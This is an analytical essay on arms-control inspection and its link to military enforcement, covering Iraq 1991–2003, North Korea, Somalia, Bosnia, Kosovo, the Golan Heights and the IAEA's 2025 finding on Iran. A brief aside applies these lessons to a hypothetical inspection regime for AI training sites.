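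One reason was that Iraq no longer had the weapons. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that it was very hard for the Iraqis to declare weapons they didn't have. Fear inside the regime may have been another reason. Blix had read that Iraqi officials destroyed anthrax and buried the remains near one of Saddam's palaces, then did not dare admit how close to the palace it was. He said this needed checking. If true, the officials were more afraid of Saddam than of an American invasion, and a troop build-up was unlikely to make them talk.

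Iraq's cooperation in 2002–2003 is also weaker evidence that threats get inspectors in because Iraq had little to hide, so it gave up much less by admitting them than a state with banned weapons would. In 1991, when Iraq still had calutrons to hide, it obstructed the inspectors even though it had just lost a war. The later cooperation shows that a threat can overcome pride, suspicion and habit, but not that it would make a government reveal a major weapons programme it was hiding.

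Blix himself used the threat. On 27 January 2003 he told the Council that Iraq still seemed not to have come to terms with disarmament. He later called this a little too harsh, and said his only ulterior motive had been to warn the Iraqis that time was running out. They became more active from the end of January. But some in Washington took his criticism to mean he would support their case for war, and Blix accepted that he had probably raised such expectations. Criticism meant to frighten a host into opening its files can also encourage a government that is considering an attack.

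### The inspectors run out of time

On 7 March Blix estimated that resolving the main remaining questions would take "not years, nor weeks, but months," even if Iraq cooperated and the outside pressure continued. Britain suggested giving Iraq a set of disarmament tasks to complete by a deadline, and Blix supported the idea as a chance to avoid war. But he saw a problem with the task concerning mobile biological laboratories. These did not exist, so Iraq could not hand them over and could only agree to roadside checks and helicopter patrols that might persuade others that there were none. Blix thought the plan failed because the Americans would not allow it enough time.

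Blix had warned Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that it would be "paradoxical and absurd" to invade with 250,000 men and find very little, according to the Iraq Inquiry's report. But he also told Blair that he tended to think Iraq was still hiding weapons. The inspectors made their last visits on 17 March. The UN withdrew its international staff the next day, with Iraq's full cooperation, and the war began on 19 March. UNMOVIC had worked in Iraq for less than four months.

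### Soldiers at the inspectors' side

In a 2002 collection, the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, had proposed a different way of using force. The collection grew out of discussions among military officers, regional experts and former inspectors, including UNSCOM's first chairman, Rolf Ekéus. Jessica Mathews, the Endowment's president, called the plan "coercive inspections" and presented it as a middle course between doing nothing and invading.

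Mathews thought Saddam would never willingly stop pursuing banned weapons but cared most about staying in power. He would give them up only if he was convinced that his regime would otherwise certainly be destroyed. Mathews therefore argued that the Security Council should create an Inspections Implementation Force to get inspectors into any site at once, and that any serious obstruction should open the way to an invasion.

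Charles Boyd, a retired American air force general, worked out the military side. He suggested:

- an armoured cavalry regiment on the border between Jordan and Iraq
- one or two air-mobile brigades in eastern Turkey
- two or more brigades in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, with enough infrastructure for a much larger force
- two to three times the aircraft and personnel that were then enforcing Iraq's no-fly zones
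- riot-control units, in case crowds gathered to block a site

UNMOVIC's chairman would choose the sites and decide whether soldiers should accompany the inspectors. Many visits would not need soldiers, and their presence might do harm at interviews. When the chairman wanted an escort, the force's commander would decide its size and tell Iraq where, and for how long, its military aircraft could not fly and its ground troops could not assemble or move. If Iraq broke these restrictions, the force could attack the aircraft or troops involved and the bases they had come from, and the United States would be free to invade. The chairman could also withdraw his inspectors from a site and call for aircraft to destroy it.

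That last power would have joined inspection to enforcement more closely than any regime described so far did. Even the officers who inspected Germany in the 1920s had to report to their governments and wait. Under Boyd's plan, one UN official could suspect a building, fail to get a satisfactory look at it and have it bombed, without any outside body reviewing the evidence. The Council could dismiss him, but was not supposed to interfere in his daily decisions.

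Boyd also asked for a force that would be hard to build, because it had to be small and international enough not to look like an army seeking an excuse to invade, yet able to become an invasion force quickly if Iraq obstructed inspections. The United States would supply most of the troops and presumably the commander. Iraqi generals would have had no way to tell whether brigades in Kuwait were there to support inspections or to invade.

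Mathews knew this, and her plan required the United States to promise not to take unilateral military action for as long as the inspections were working, and to make Iraq believe the promise. Without it, she wrote, Iraq would have no reason to comply and might want to keep any weapons it had for the coming war. She also opposed a fixed deadline, because Iraq could try to delay until it passed.

Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that he was "aghast" at the idea of armed inspections. He wanted to get information from the Iraqis through conversation, and did not think he could do so while looking like an occupying army. He was also afraid that a small clash at a gate could start a war nobody had decided on. He told Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, "It is out of your hands." Armed inspections came up while governments were preparing Resolution 1441, but they dropped the idea.

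It seems fairest to call the plan a series of armed searches, each of which could have turned into an invasion. "Occupation" is too strong a word for the plan as a whole, because the soldiers would mostly have stayed outside Iraq and would not have governed it. But Boyd wanted enough aircraft to immobilise Iraqi forces across two-thirds of the country for up to 24 hours, and Cirincione mentioned "limited occupation" as one possible form of the military operation. On days when the force was in use, Iraq would not have controlled its army in much of the country.

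UNMOVIC's experience later supported half of Carnegie's argument. A credible threat of invasion got the inspectors in, but they did not need soldiers beside them. By early 2003 they lacked good information about where to look, which troops could not have provided. Blix told Blair that only three of the sites his teams had visited on the basis of intelligence had produced any result.

### North Korea refuses in 1993

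Ten years earlier, as head of the IAEA, Blix had been refused access without military force to back him. North Korea had declared a small amount of plutonium, but the agency's analysis of samples in 1992 suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to hold waste from the separation. In February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection, which the agency can demand when routine visits and the state's own information are not enough. North Korea replied that the sites were military and refused.

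The IAEA's Board backed Blix on 25 February, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. The procedure worked as the IAEA's founders intended and took less than two months. In May the Council called on North Korea to honour its obligations but imposed no penalty. China, which could have vetoed sanctions, abstained even from this vote.

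In direct talks, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. The following spring North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had made. Washington began to seek sanctions and considered military action, and North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and in October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and the promise of two modern power reactors. It did not have to account fully for its past nuclear activities until much of the work on those reactors was complete.

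The agreement collapsed before reaching that point, and the IAEA never carried out its special inspection. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, while UNMOVIC was moving freely around Iraq.

This partly succeeded, because inspectors watched the frozen plants for eight years. But they got in through a bargain between two governments that postponed the visit the agency had asked for. The comparison with Iraq also shows that getting inspectors in depends heavily on the country. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, so everyone knew that an attack would be far more dangerous than one on Iraq. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that inspectors had seen warning signs in North Korea and Iran, but that getting governments to act was "the greater problem."

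### The right that nobody uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, should have made refusals much rarer. Under Article IX, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. But no state is publicly known to have demanded a challenge inspection.

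Governments rarely explain why they did not request an inspection, so the reasons are partly guesswork. Having to accuse another state in public is a more likely obstacle than the voting rule, which can hardly be the reason. The accuser may have to reveal intelligence to show that its request is serious, and can expect a request to inspect one of its own plants in return. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it. They could easily find nothing even if the state is guilty, because it is allowed to keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country and can then manage what they see. Members also have less dramatic options, such as private talks. After chemical attacks in Syria, the OPCW sent fact-finding missions instead.

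An automatic trigger would allow an inspection without any government having to accuse another. In the invented agreement on AI training, the rules could require a visit whenever a site's power load stays flat for seven weeks. The host could not treat such a visit as an insult. False alarms would lead to some pointless visits, which is acceptable if nothing worse follows. But a company that knew the rule could avoid a visit by making its load dip every night, so governments would still need the right to ask for an inspection on other grounds.

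A trigger could also set the consequence of a refusal. Chip deliveries might stop if inspectors were still kept out after three days, and resume when they got in. A board would have less to argue about, because it is much easier to establish that inspectors were kept out than to work out what a computer was doing inside. The penalty should be easy to reverse, because a refusal may have an honest reason, and it would also have to be harsh enough to deter refusals. A rule like this might have worried a country that depended on foreign trade, but North Korea had little to lose in 1993.

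### When the threat belongs to someone else

UNMOVIC stayed separate from the governments whose troops had got it into Iraq. Its reports did not give Washington the evidence it wanted, and the IAEA directly contradicted American and British claims. According to New Lines Magazine, IAEA inspectors showed that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were forged, and that aluminium tubes supposedly meant for enriching uranium were for permitted rockets. Iraq is only one case, though a demanding one, but it shows that an inspectorate can benefit from a threat without taking orders from the state that makes it.

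The inspectors could not call off the threat, however. Mathews had warned that Iraq needed to believe cooperation would save it, but Washington never promised that it would. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that after September 2001 the American administration had turned its attention to regime change in Iraq. If that was the aim, no report on weapons could have fully satisfied Washington. Iraq also cooperated more as war approached, when the governments preparing to attack had the least reason to wait. This may be a general problem with such threats, since a host will hold back until it believes the danger is real, and by then the other side may no longer want to stop.

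A smaller force might have been able to wait longer. According to the New Statesman, Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that military pressure could have kept the inspections going until they were complete, but he doubted that this required 250,000 men. A government that wants to support inspectors should therefore send a force it can keep in place for as long as the inspectors say they need. It should also state beforehand which findings would lead it to withdraw the troops. If it does neither, or loses interest in the reports once they become favourable to the host, it is probably preparing to act without the inspectors. After Blix became more positive about Iraq, he noticed that the American press began to report that Washington no longer looked to him for help.

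The UN's monitoring of Iraq had no end date, but no government can keep an army on a border indefinitely. Blix admitted to the Iraq Inquiry that Saddam would have tried to get rid of the monitors once the pressure eased. He thought they would still have been worth having, because expelling them would itself have been a warning.

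## Inspecting where troops are deployed: the peacekeeping record

UNMOVIC's inspectors left Iraq just before the war began, but peacekeepers usually live among the people they report on. Troops who may use force against those people often work in the same streets. The United Nations has run peacekeeping missions since 1948 to watch ceasefire lines, search weapons stores and check that armies withdraw. Several of these missions have shown what happens to inspectors when shooting starts nearby, which has rarely happened under arms control treaties.

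### From unarmed observers to "robust" peacekeeping

In May 1948 the Security Council created the UN Truce Supervision Organization (UNTSO) to supervise a truce in the first Arab–Israeli war. According to *Traditional peacekeeping* (Dorn, 2011), UNTSO's observers were unarmed and remain so today. They investigated complaints, tried to settle them on the spot and reported to UNTSO's chief of staff. He could protest to the government concerned or, in serious cases, inform the UN secretary-general, but he could not punish anyone.

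The UN first sent an armed peacekeeping force in 1956, to separate the Egyptian and Israeli armies. Dag Hammarskjöld, then secretary-general, set out principles for it that later missions inherited. The United Nations (2008) restated them in a guide for its staff:

- **Consent.** The main parties to the conflict agree to the mission. Without their consent, it risks becoming a party to the conflict itself.
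- **Impartiality.** The mission favours no party, but it does not have to stay neutral when one of them breaks the agreement.
- **Limited force.** Peacekeepers use force only to defend themselves or their mandate.

The words "or their mandate" determine whether inspectors may use force to reach a site. Suppose gunmen block the road to a weapons store that peacekeepers have a mandate to inspect. If the peacekeepers may defend only themselves, they have to turn back or negotiate. If they may also defend their mandate, they can force their way through, and are then inspecting and enforcing at the same time.

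*The Use of Force in UN Peace Operations* (Findlay, 2002) traces this wider rule to the missions of the 1960s and 1970s. The rule gained support after UN troops failed to stop massacres in Rwanda and Bosnia in the 1990s. In 2000 a panel chaired by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi kept the three principles, but wanted missions strong enough to defend their mandates. It also argued that impartiality did not require the UN to treat victims and aggressors alike.

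The 2008 guide compares a peacekeeping mission to a good referee, who is impartial but penalises fouls. A referee both spots fouls and punishes them, so the comparison is awkward for anyone who wants to separate inspection from enforcement. Yet the guide also says that United Nations missions "are not an enforcement tool". It reconciles the two by distinguishing "robust" peacekeeping from peace enforcement. In robust peacekeeping, troops use force at the tactical level, for example against a militia attacking civilians, with the consent of the host government or the main parties. Peace enforcement does not need that consent and can involve war against the host government or one of the main parties.

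The guide acknowledges that the boundary between the two "may appear blurred at times", but official doctrine still holds that it exists. Commentators have been more doubtful. Bardalai (2022) calls the interpretation of the three principles "highly contested" and argues that their ambiguity affects how missions perform, but this is a criticism of unclear rules. The stronger claim, that anyone who monitors armed groups will end up enforcing, is an inference from cases such as Somalia and does not appear in the doctrine.

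The British Army took the opposite view in its mid-1990s manual *Wider Peacekeeping*, which treated consent as the dividing line between peacekeeping and peace enforcement. A mission could use some force against a local gang without losing the general consent of the parties. If it lost that consent, it would be at war and could not easily return to peacekeeping. British doctrine dropped this "consent divide" in 1998. The new version treated consent as something that rises and falls, and that a mission can win back with incentives and pressure. A force strong enough for combat could therefore enforce an agreement and later return to monitoring it, provided it acted against whichever side broke the agreement.

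Each manual based a general rule on very few wars. The first appeared soon after the intervention in Somalia had gone badly, and the second after NATO troops had done well in Bosnia.

### Somalia, 5 June 1993

The mandate of the UN's second operation in Somalia, UNOSOM II, combined monitoring and enforcement. In March 1993 the leaders of 15 Somali political movements agreed to disarm. According to the United Nations, UNOSOM II was to check that the factions kept their ceasefire, act against any that broke it, control their heavy weapons and seize unauthorised small arms.

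UNOSOM II took over from a larger American-led force on 4 May with barely 18,000 of its planned 28,000 troops. The Pakistanis who replaced American marines in south Mogadishu had no flak jackets, and their vehicles were still at sea. UNOSOM II had also offended General Mohamed Farah Aidid, whose faction was one of the two main sides in the civil war. The UN commission of inquiry later found that UN officials had manoeuvred to replace him as chairman of a political conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Red-Faced United Nations Keeps Lid on Somalia Report* (1994). Aidid responded with virulent propaganda on his station, Radio Mogadishu.

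In early June UNOSOM II decided to re-inspect five sites where Aidid's faction was allowed to store weapons. One of them shared its premises with Radio Mogadishu. Findlay reports that the UN had asked the Pakistani contingent for a plan to shut down or silence the station, and that the plan had leaked to the faction. The inspection team included an American radio technician. UNOSOM II's officials disagreed about whether the inspection was a cover for scouting the station. The inspection teams were so large and well armed that the commission of inquiry did not doubt UNOSOM II was ready to use force if the faction refused to cooperate.

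On 4 June two American officers formally notified the faction of the inspection. One of the faction's officers objected and warned that there would be "war". Nobody told the Pakistani soldiers who were to escort the inspectors about the warning, and they set out the next day in unarmoured vehicles.

The inspectors finished their work, including at the radio station, and withdrew safely. Angry crowds then confronted UN troops elsewhere in the city, and militiamen used the crowds as cover to attack them. One fight, near a cigarette factory, lasted two to three hours. American helicopters and Italian tanks arrived too late to help much. Most of the American quick reaction force was in another city, Kismayo, and nobody had alerted the reserves.

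Findlay reports 24 Pakistanis killed and 57 wounded, while the United Nations reports 25 killed and 54 wounded. The UN also quotes Jonathan Howe, the retired American admiral who headed the mission, as saying that 12 of the soldiers had been helping to unload food at a feeding station. The militia evidently did not limit its attacks to soldiers involved in the inspection.

The next day the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" against those responsible, including arrest and trial. The United States kept Aidid's name out of the resolution because nobody had proved his guilt, but pressed for it to name his faction. On 12 June UNOSOM II began attacking the faction's weapons sites and took Radio Mogadishu from it. The seizure would have confirmed the suspicions of anyone who had read the leaked plan, but it does not prove that the inspection had been a cover, because the ambush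 had changed the UN's aims by then. On 17 June Howe called for Aidid's arrest and offered a reward of $25,000.

Human Rights Watch (1994) noted that UNOSOM II immediately blamed Aidid, before anyone had established what had happened. The American law professor Tom Farer investigated and reported in August, and both he and the commission of inquiry implicated Aidid's faction. UNOSOM II had guessed correctly, but it began punishing the faction about two months before it had an assessment of the evidence.

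The commission concluded that the inspection had been unwise and had probably exceeded the mandate because it suggested peace enforcement. It said that the UN's political errors had provoked the attacks, and called the task of disarming the factions "too pretentious in relation to the instruments and to the will to implement it".

On paper, much of the force in Somalia was separate from the UN. The American combat units answered to American commanders, partly because Washington didn't want them to appear to serve under the UN. The US Rangers who joined the hunt for Aidid reported to a headquarters in Florida, bypassing even the American general who was UNOSOM II's deputy commander. The UN therefore had little control over the troops who did most to shape its reputation in Mogadishu. After 18 Americans died in a raid on 3 October, President Clinton announced a withdrawal, and the UN had little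 choice but to give up the hunt.

Merging inspection with enforcement was only one cause of this failure. Aidid might well have resisted anyone who tried to disarm him, and better-equipped soldiers might have survived the ambush. But UNOSOM II gave his faction good reason to believe an inspection could be the first stage of an attack.

### Bosnia: hostages in May, bombing in August

In Bosnia, inspection and enforcement were only partly separate. The UN's military observers were unarmed and NATO flew the bombers, but NATO needed the UN's approval for air strikes, an arrangement known as the "dual key". The UN therefore shared in decisions to bomb the Bosnian Serbs while its observers and lightly armed soldiers were scattered across territory the Serbs controlled.

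In May 1995 the Bosnian Serb army ignored a UN ultimatum over heavy weapons around Sarajevo. NATO aircraft bombed ammunition stores near Pale, the Bosnian Serb headquarters, on 25 and 26 May. The Bosnian Serbs then seized several hundred UN personnel. They handcuffed or chained some, including unarmed observers, beside likely targets and showed them on television. NATO stopped bombing, and the Bosnian Serbs released the last hostages in June.

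Being unarmed made the observers easier to capture. They were valuable as hostages because the governments that could order more strikes also wanted them back alive. A completely separate chain of command would not have removed that value as long as those governments cared what happened to them.

Over the summer the UN withdrew its people from many exposed positions, and a more heavily armed reaction force with artillery arrived near Sarajevo. At the end of August, after a mortar attack on a market in the city, NATO began a much larger bombing campaign. The Serbs had far fewer UN personnel within reach, and they did not carry out a second mass hostage-taking. Croatian and Bosnian government offensives were also weakening the Serbs by then, so the bombing alone did not bring them to the peace talks. The comparison between May and August is still useful, because the parties and the aircraft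 were largely the same but the UN had moved its people.

After the Dayton peace agreement, a NATO-led force of about 60,000 monitored the military terms and had the power to enforce them. It did not suffer a similar hostage crisis. Its record is the best evidence for the later British doctrine, and it counts against a general rule that inspectors must never carry the threat of force. However, the parties had by then signed a settlement, and few inspectorates will have an army of that size.

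### Kosovo: verifiers under a threat to bomb

The Kosovo Verification Mission was more clearly separate from the force behind it. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes almost every European state plus the United States and Canada, ran the mission with unarmed staff, while NATO threatened to bomb Yugoslavia. Yugoslav and Serbian forces were fighting the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), Albanian guerrillas who wanted independence.

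Loquai's *Kosovo* is a detailed account, written mainly from the OSCE's perspective and critical of the later war. On 13 October 1998 the American envoy Richard Holbrooke and the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, agreed that up to 2,000 verifiers would check whether the two sides were meeting the Security Council's demands. The same day, NATO authorised air strikes, which would have begun on 17 October without an agreement. Participants in the talks believed the threat made Belgrade accept the verifiers.

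During the follow-up talks, Belgrade repeatedly asked NATO to withdraw its threat to bomb, but NATO kept the threat in place. NATO also ran its own surveillance flights over Kosovo in close cooperation with the verifiers, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *NATO Verification Mission and Extraction Force (EF)*. Belgrade could therefore reasonably assume that what the verifiers saw might reach NATO.

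The mission's leadership did little to correct that impression. The OSCE's chairman skipped the usual consultation among members and appointed an American diplomat, William Walker, to head the mission. A day earlier, Washington had presented a finished plan for the mission's structure while other governments were still working out what they wanted. In mid-November the OSCE had only 60 staff in its headquarters and training centre, working with nearly 300 diplomatic observers, about 60% of whom were American.

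Even so, the first weeks went fairly well. Yugoslavia withdrew many of its troops, and by late November no refugees were living in the open. The OSCE first inspected the Yugoslav army's weapons on 11 December and found nothing significant to object to. Loquai reports that the observers calmed disputes and made civilians feel safer.

But NATO was threatening only the Yugoslav side. As Yugoslav forces withdrew, the KLA returned to the areas they had left and continued to attack them. KLA members said they were disappointed that NATO had not intervened but were confident that they could still get it to do so. If that was their plan, peace would have prevented the intervention they wanted, so they had a motive to provoke Serbian retaliation that the verifiers would report. The threat that had brought the verifiers into Kosovo therefore also gave one of the inspected parties a reason to make the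 agreement fail.

By December Serbs in Kosovo were protesting against the OSCE, accusing it and the United States of supporting the KLA. In January 1999 Walker visited the village of Račak, where about 45 Albanians had died, and publicly accused Serbian forces of a massacre. Belgrade disputed this and ordered him to leave, though it later suspended the order. Western governments largely accepted his account. Even if he was right, the head of an inspecting mission had announced a finding within hours, while NATO was considering whether to act on such findings.

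Allegations of intelligence links added to the distrust after the war. In March 2000 the Sunday Times, citing American intelligence sources, reported that CIA officers had worked among the monitors and developed ties with the KLA. Because these accounts were anonymous and published a year later, they are weaker evidence than the American admissions about UNSCOM. They also came too late to explain Serbian hostility in December 1998, which NATO's open threat and Walker's nationality were probably enough to cause.

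On 1 February the United States asked the OSCE to prepare for a quick withdrawal in case of air strikes. France objected because negotiations were still under way. At the end of the month the Yugoslav army called up reservists and prepared bridges for demolition. Belgrade said it was preparing for a NATO attack. Loquai considers this explanation militarily plausible, although the moves broke the October agreement.

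The talks broke down on 19 March, and the verifiers left the next day. By then the mission had reached only about 65% of its maximum size. The OSCE (1999) said it withdrew because the situation for its unarmed staff had gradually deteriorated. The Dutch Ministry of Defence also says that the Yugoslav authorities were increasingly hampering the verifiers. Loquai doubts that this was the real reason, because the mission had completed 120 patrols without difficulty on 18 March. He thinks its leaders wanted above all to get the verifiers out before the air strikes exposed them to Serbian violence. Both explanations may be true, and after Bosnia it would have been reckless to leave unarmed staff in place during the air strikes.

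The withdrawal protected the verifiers. NATO had stationed an extraction force to rescue them if necessary, but they drove out to Macedonia without its help. In a farewell to his local staff, published by the OSCE (1999), Walker said the unarmed approach "had its limits".

NATO began bombing on 24 March. As in Iraq before Operation Desert Fox, the inspectors' departure had removed an obstacle to an attack. It had also removed most of the outside witnesses. Yugoslav forces then drove hundreds of thousands of Albanians out of Kosovo.

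Loquai believes that a faster deployment and more pressure on the Albanian side could have produced a peaceful settlement in late 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *Kosovo* instead attributes the bombing to Milošević's rejection of the peace plan and his escalating use of force. Loquai's own account shows that both sides violated the agreement, so a perfectly neutral mission might have failed as well.

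### Observers who had no force behind them

The older observer missions had less force available and often had better relations with the parties. In the mid-1950s the Jordanian army rushed troops to the West Bank after hearing that Israel might attack Jerusalem. UNTSO's chief of staff, the Canadian general E. L. M. Burns, spoke to the Israeli foreign minister, who said there was no concentration of troops. Burns's observers had found none either. The Jordanian commander agreed to pull back if further inspections confirmed this, and they did. Jordanian agents had apparently raised the alarm after merely watching traffic on some roads into Jerusalem.

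Neither government wanted a war that week, so accurate information was enough to prevent one. UNTSO could do little when a government did want to fight. Dorn writes that Israel detained six observers before a raid in 1955 to keep them from seeing the preparations. UNTSO could not prevent the wars of 1956 and 1967. Its process for settling complaints also broke down because there were too many. By October 1966, the commission for Israel and Syria had about 66,000 unresolved complaints, divided fairly evenly between the two countries.

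The UN Disengagement Observer Force (UNDOF), which has worked on the Golan Heights since 1974, had a more manageable task. Israel and Syria had agreed to keep their armies apart and limit their forces near the line. UNDOF inspected both sides every two weeks to check those limits, accompanied by a liaison officer from the side it was inspecting. It gave its findings to both governments at the same time and did not publish them. Both sides sometimes restricted its movements, but Dorn judged in 2011 that monitoring had generally gone smoothly.

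UNDOF also received intelligence from the United States, presumably from satellites. An inspectorate can therefore have ties to American intelligence without ruining its reputation. UNSCOM's ties did much more damage because Washington took information for itself and wanted to remove the government under inspection.

| Mission | Who held the force | Whom it threatened | What happened to the inspectors |
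|---|---|---|---|
| Golan Heights, from 1974 | The Israeli and Syrian armies | Each other | Both sides escorted them and occasionally obstructed them |
| Somalia, June 1993 | UN troops and separate American units | Mainly Aidid's faction | They finished their work, but militiamen attacked UN troops elsewhere |
| Bosnia, May 1995 | NATO, with the UN's approval | The Bosnian Serbs | The Serbs took hostages |
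| Kosovo, 1998–1999 | NATO | The Yugoslav government | Belgrade cooperated at first, obstructed them later and let them leave |

The Golan had several conditions that the other three cases lacked. Two governments controlled the armed forces near the line. Both accepted the same kind of inspection, and each could defend itself if the other cheated, so no outsider had to be ready to bomb either of them. Any of these conditions could explain the better result, and four missions are too few to tell which mattered most. The UN also tends to send small observer missions to places where both sides already want calm, so a good record may mean that the task was easier, as with the treaties that Downs and colleagues discussed.

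UNDOF's later history suggests that government control of the area mattered. During the Syrian civil war, armed groups that had never signed the 1974 agreement moved in, and UNDOF's good relations with Israel and Syria did not protect its peacekeepers from them. In August 2014 one of these groups, the Nusra Front, captured 45 Fijian peacekeepers, who later went free. The UN withdrew from many of its positions on the Syrian side.

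### What the inspected party looks at

A militia commander or a president who receives inspectors wants to know what will happen to him after they report. He can learn only part of this from the organisation chart, so he will also notice which country the head of mission comes from, whose aircraft are overhead and what happened the last time someone wrote a critical report. In Kosovo the OSCE and NATO had separate commands, but Belgrade had admitted the OSCE's verifiers under a NATO threat and could expect NATO to use what they found.

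A host under threat may still cooperate with inspectors. Yugoslavia cooperated substantially with the verifiers under threat of attack in the autumn of 1998, as Iraq later did with UNMOVIC. But once a host expects an attack whether or not it cooperates, or the attack has begun, it gains little from protecting inspectors and may gain something from seizing them.

Some warning signs were visible before the worst happened:

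- An inspection had a second possible purpose, as the radio technician suggested in Mogadishu.
- Threats did not reach the people at risk, such as the Pakistani escort.
- The mission had staff within reach of a party that its partners were about to bomb.
- One side expected to gain from a breakdown, as the KLA did.
- The governments making the threat began planning to evacuate inspectors while negotiations continued.

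The last of these is ambiguous, because a responsible mission plans for evacuation even when it does not expect an attack. It should prepare routes, vehicles and a rescue force at the start, when such planning will seem routine. In Kosovo, the OSCE had only about 40 armoured vehicles by the end of December, one for every seven verifiers, and Yugoslavia refused entry to a Swiss rescue helicopter. A mission that waits for a crisis to ask for these may not get them, and the request will look like a sign that bombing is close.

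A separate command is worth having, but it should separate decisions about force as well as personnel. If inspectors have a vote on air strikes, as the UN had in Bosnia, the targets will hold them responsible. Without a vote, they may lose the power to delay a strike until their people are safe. A possible compromise is to give inspectors the right to advance warning, but not to approve or veto strikes. However, the enforcing governments would have to trust the mission to keep the planned strike secret, and any sudden withdrawal would reveal it.

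Inspectors can also make their purpose easier to believe. They can keep inspections separate from tasks such as closing a radio station, apply the same checks to every party and give each the same findings, as UNDOF did. Governments that threaten force should say what they will do if the other side breaks the agreement. These steps would not have satisfied Aidid if he was determined to keep his weapons, but they would have given less determined parties fewer reasons to side with him.

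### Where the comparison with treaty inspection fails

Treaty inspectors normally deal with a government that controls the site and commands its guards. The United Nations warns in its guide that national leaders' consent to a peacekeeping mission does not guarantee local consent. Peacekeepers may therefore meet a militia that obeys none of those leaders. Guards at a chemical plant may delay inspectors for hours, but they are much less likely than such a militia to ambush them. Most treaty inspectorates face much less danger of hostage-taking and crowd violence than UNOSOM II did.

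Peacekeepers also work among civilians who may die within hours. If an inspector finds an undeclared stock of chemicals, a board can usually take some weeks to consider the evidence. A peacekeeper who sees militiamen surrounding a village cannot wait for a board, and most large UN missions now have a mandate to protect civilians from imminent violence. Findlay notes that the UN's failure to use force in Rwanda and Bosnia was often as controversial as its excessive force in Somalia. This is a good reason to give peacekeepers some power to enforce, even if it reduces their access, but the case is much weaker for an inspector whose evidence will be just as useful next month.

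## Reporting a violation and handing it to those who can punish

Inspectors who pass their evidence to an enforcing body can report only the facts, or add a verdict that the state has broken its obligations. Reporting only the facts keeps inspectors out of politics, but lets governments that would rather not act treat the report as a technical matter. A verdict is harder to set aside, but it gives the accused state a reason to attack the inspectors.

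If governments vote on the finding, a unanimity rule lets one ally of the accused block it, while a majority rule lets the outvoted governments call the result political. The designers must also decide whether the board must send every finding to the enforcing body or may hold some back as leverage. The enforcing body can choose its response case by case, or the agreement can set one in advance that takes effect unless somebody stops it. Governments have tried most of these arrangements on Iran. In Syria, the OPCW also had to decide whether inspectors should name the culprit.

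### Iran's first referral and the 2015 deal

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed undeclared nuclear facilities in Iran, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, reported in November 2003 that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years, but that he had no evidence so far that this work was part of a weapons programme. He listed breaches but did not call them "non-compliance", leaving that finding to the Board of Governors. The Board avoided the term for almost two years while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Tehran.

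During that time Iran gave inspectors broader access to information and places. In December 2003 it began applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that provides for this access, without ratifying it. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but postponed the report to the Security Council until February 2006. Iran stopped applying the protocol that month, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by Director General Rafael Grossi. Because of the referral, the agency lost the additional access ten months before the Security Council imposed any sanctions.

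The Security Council responded by ordering Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate, and when Iran failed to do so, it passed a series of sanctions resolutions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. Russia and China voted for the sanctions, but Iran continued enriching uranium.

In 2015 Iran agreed with six governments to roll back parts of its nuclear programme under IAEA verification, in return for a gradual lifting of sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and the next year Iran openly resumed activities the deal had banned. In February 2021 Iran again stopped applying the Additional Protocol and shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops.

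### The finding of 12 June 2025 and the attack of 13 June

The Board's next finding was mostly about past activity. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. In 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, had publicly named one of them, a warehouse at Turquzabad, and the agency took samples there the following year. In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment, which he delivered on 31 May 2025.

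He concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places that had been part of a secret, organised programme until the early 2000s. Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018, then moved it, and the agency does not know where. On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019 "constitutes non-compliance", as MyJoyOnline reported. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had submitted the resolution.

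The Board's resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), records only that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons, not that Iran was building a bomb. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, notes that the agency has no agreed definition of non-compliance, so people can easily mistake such a finding for proof of a secret weapons programme. The Board also postponed the report to the Security Council, leaving its "timing and content" to be settled later, and endorsed the talks then under way between Washington and Tehran.

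The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to see it on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that morning, so the visit never took place. The United States attacked three facilities on 22 June.

Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, wrote that Western governments had used Grossi's "absolutely biased report" to draft the resolution, and that Israel had then used the resolution as "a final pretext" for its attack, Dawn reported. Grossi replied on CNN that his report "could hardly be a basis for military action" and that any attack was a political decision. He also said the agency had no indication of a systematic Iranian programme to produce a nuclear weapon, according to News Sniffer's *UN watchdog report ‘hardly’ justification for attack on Iran*.

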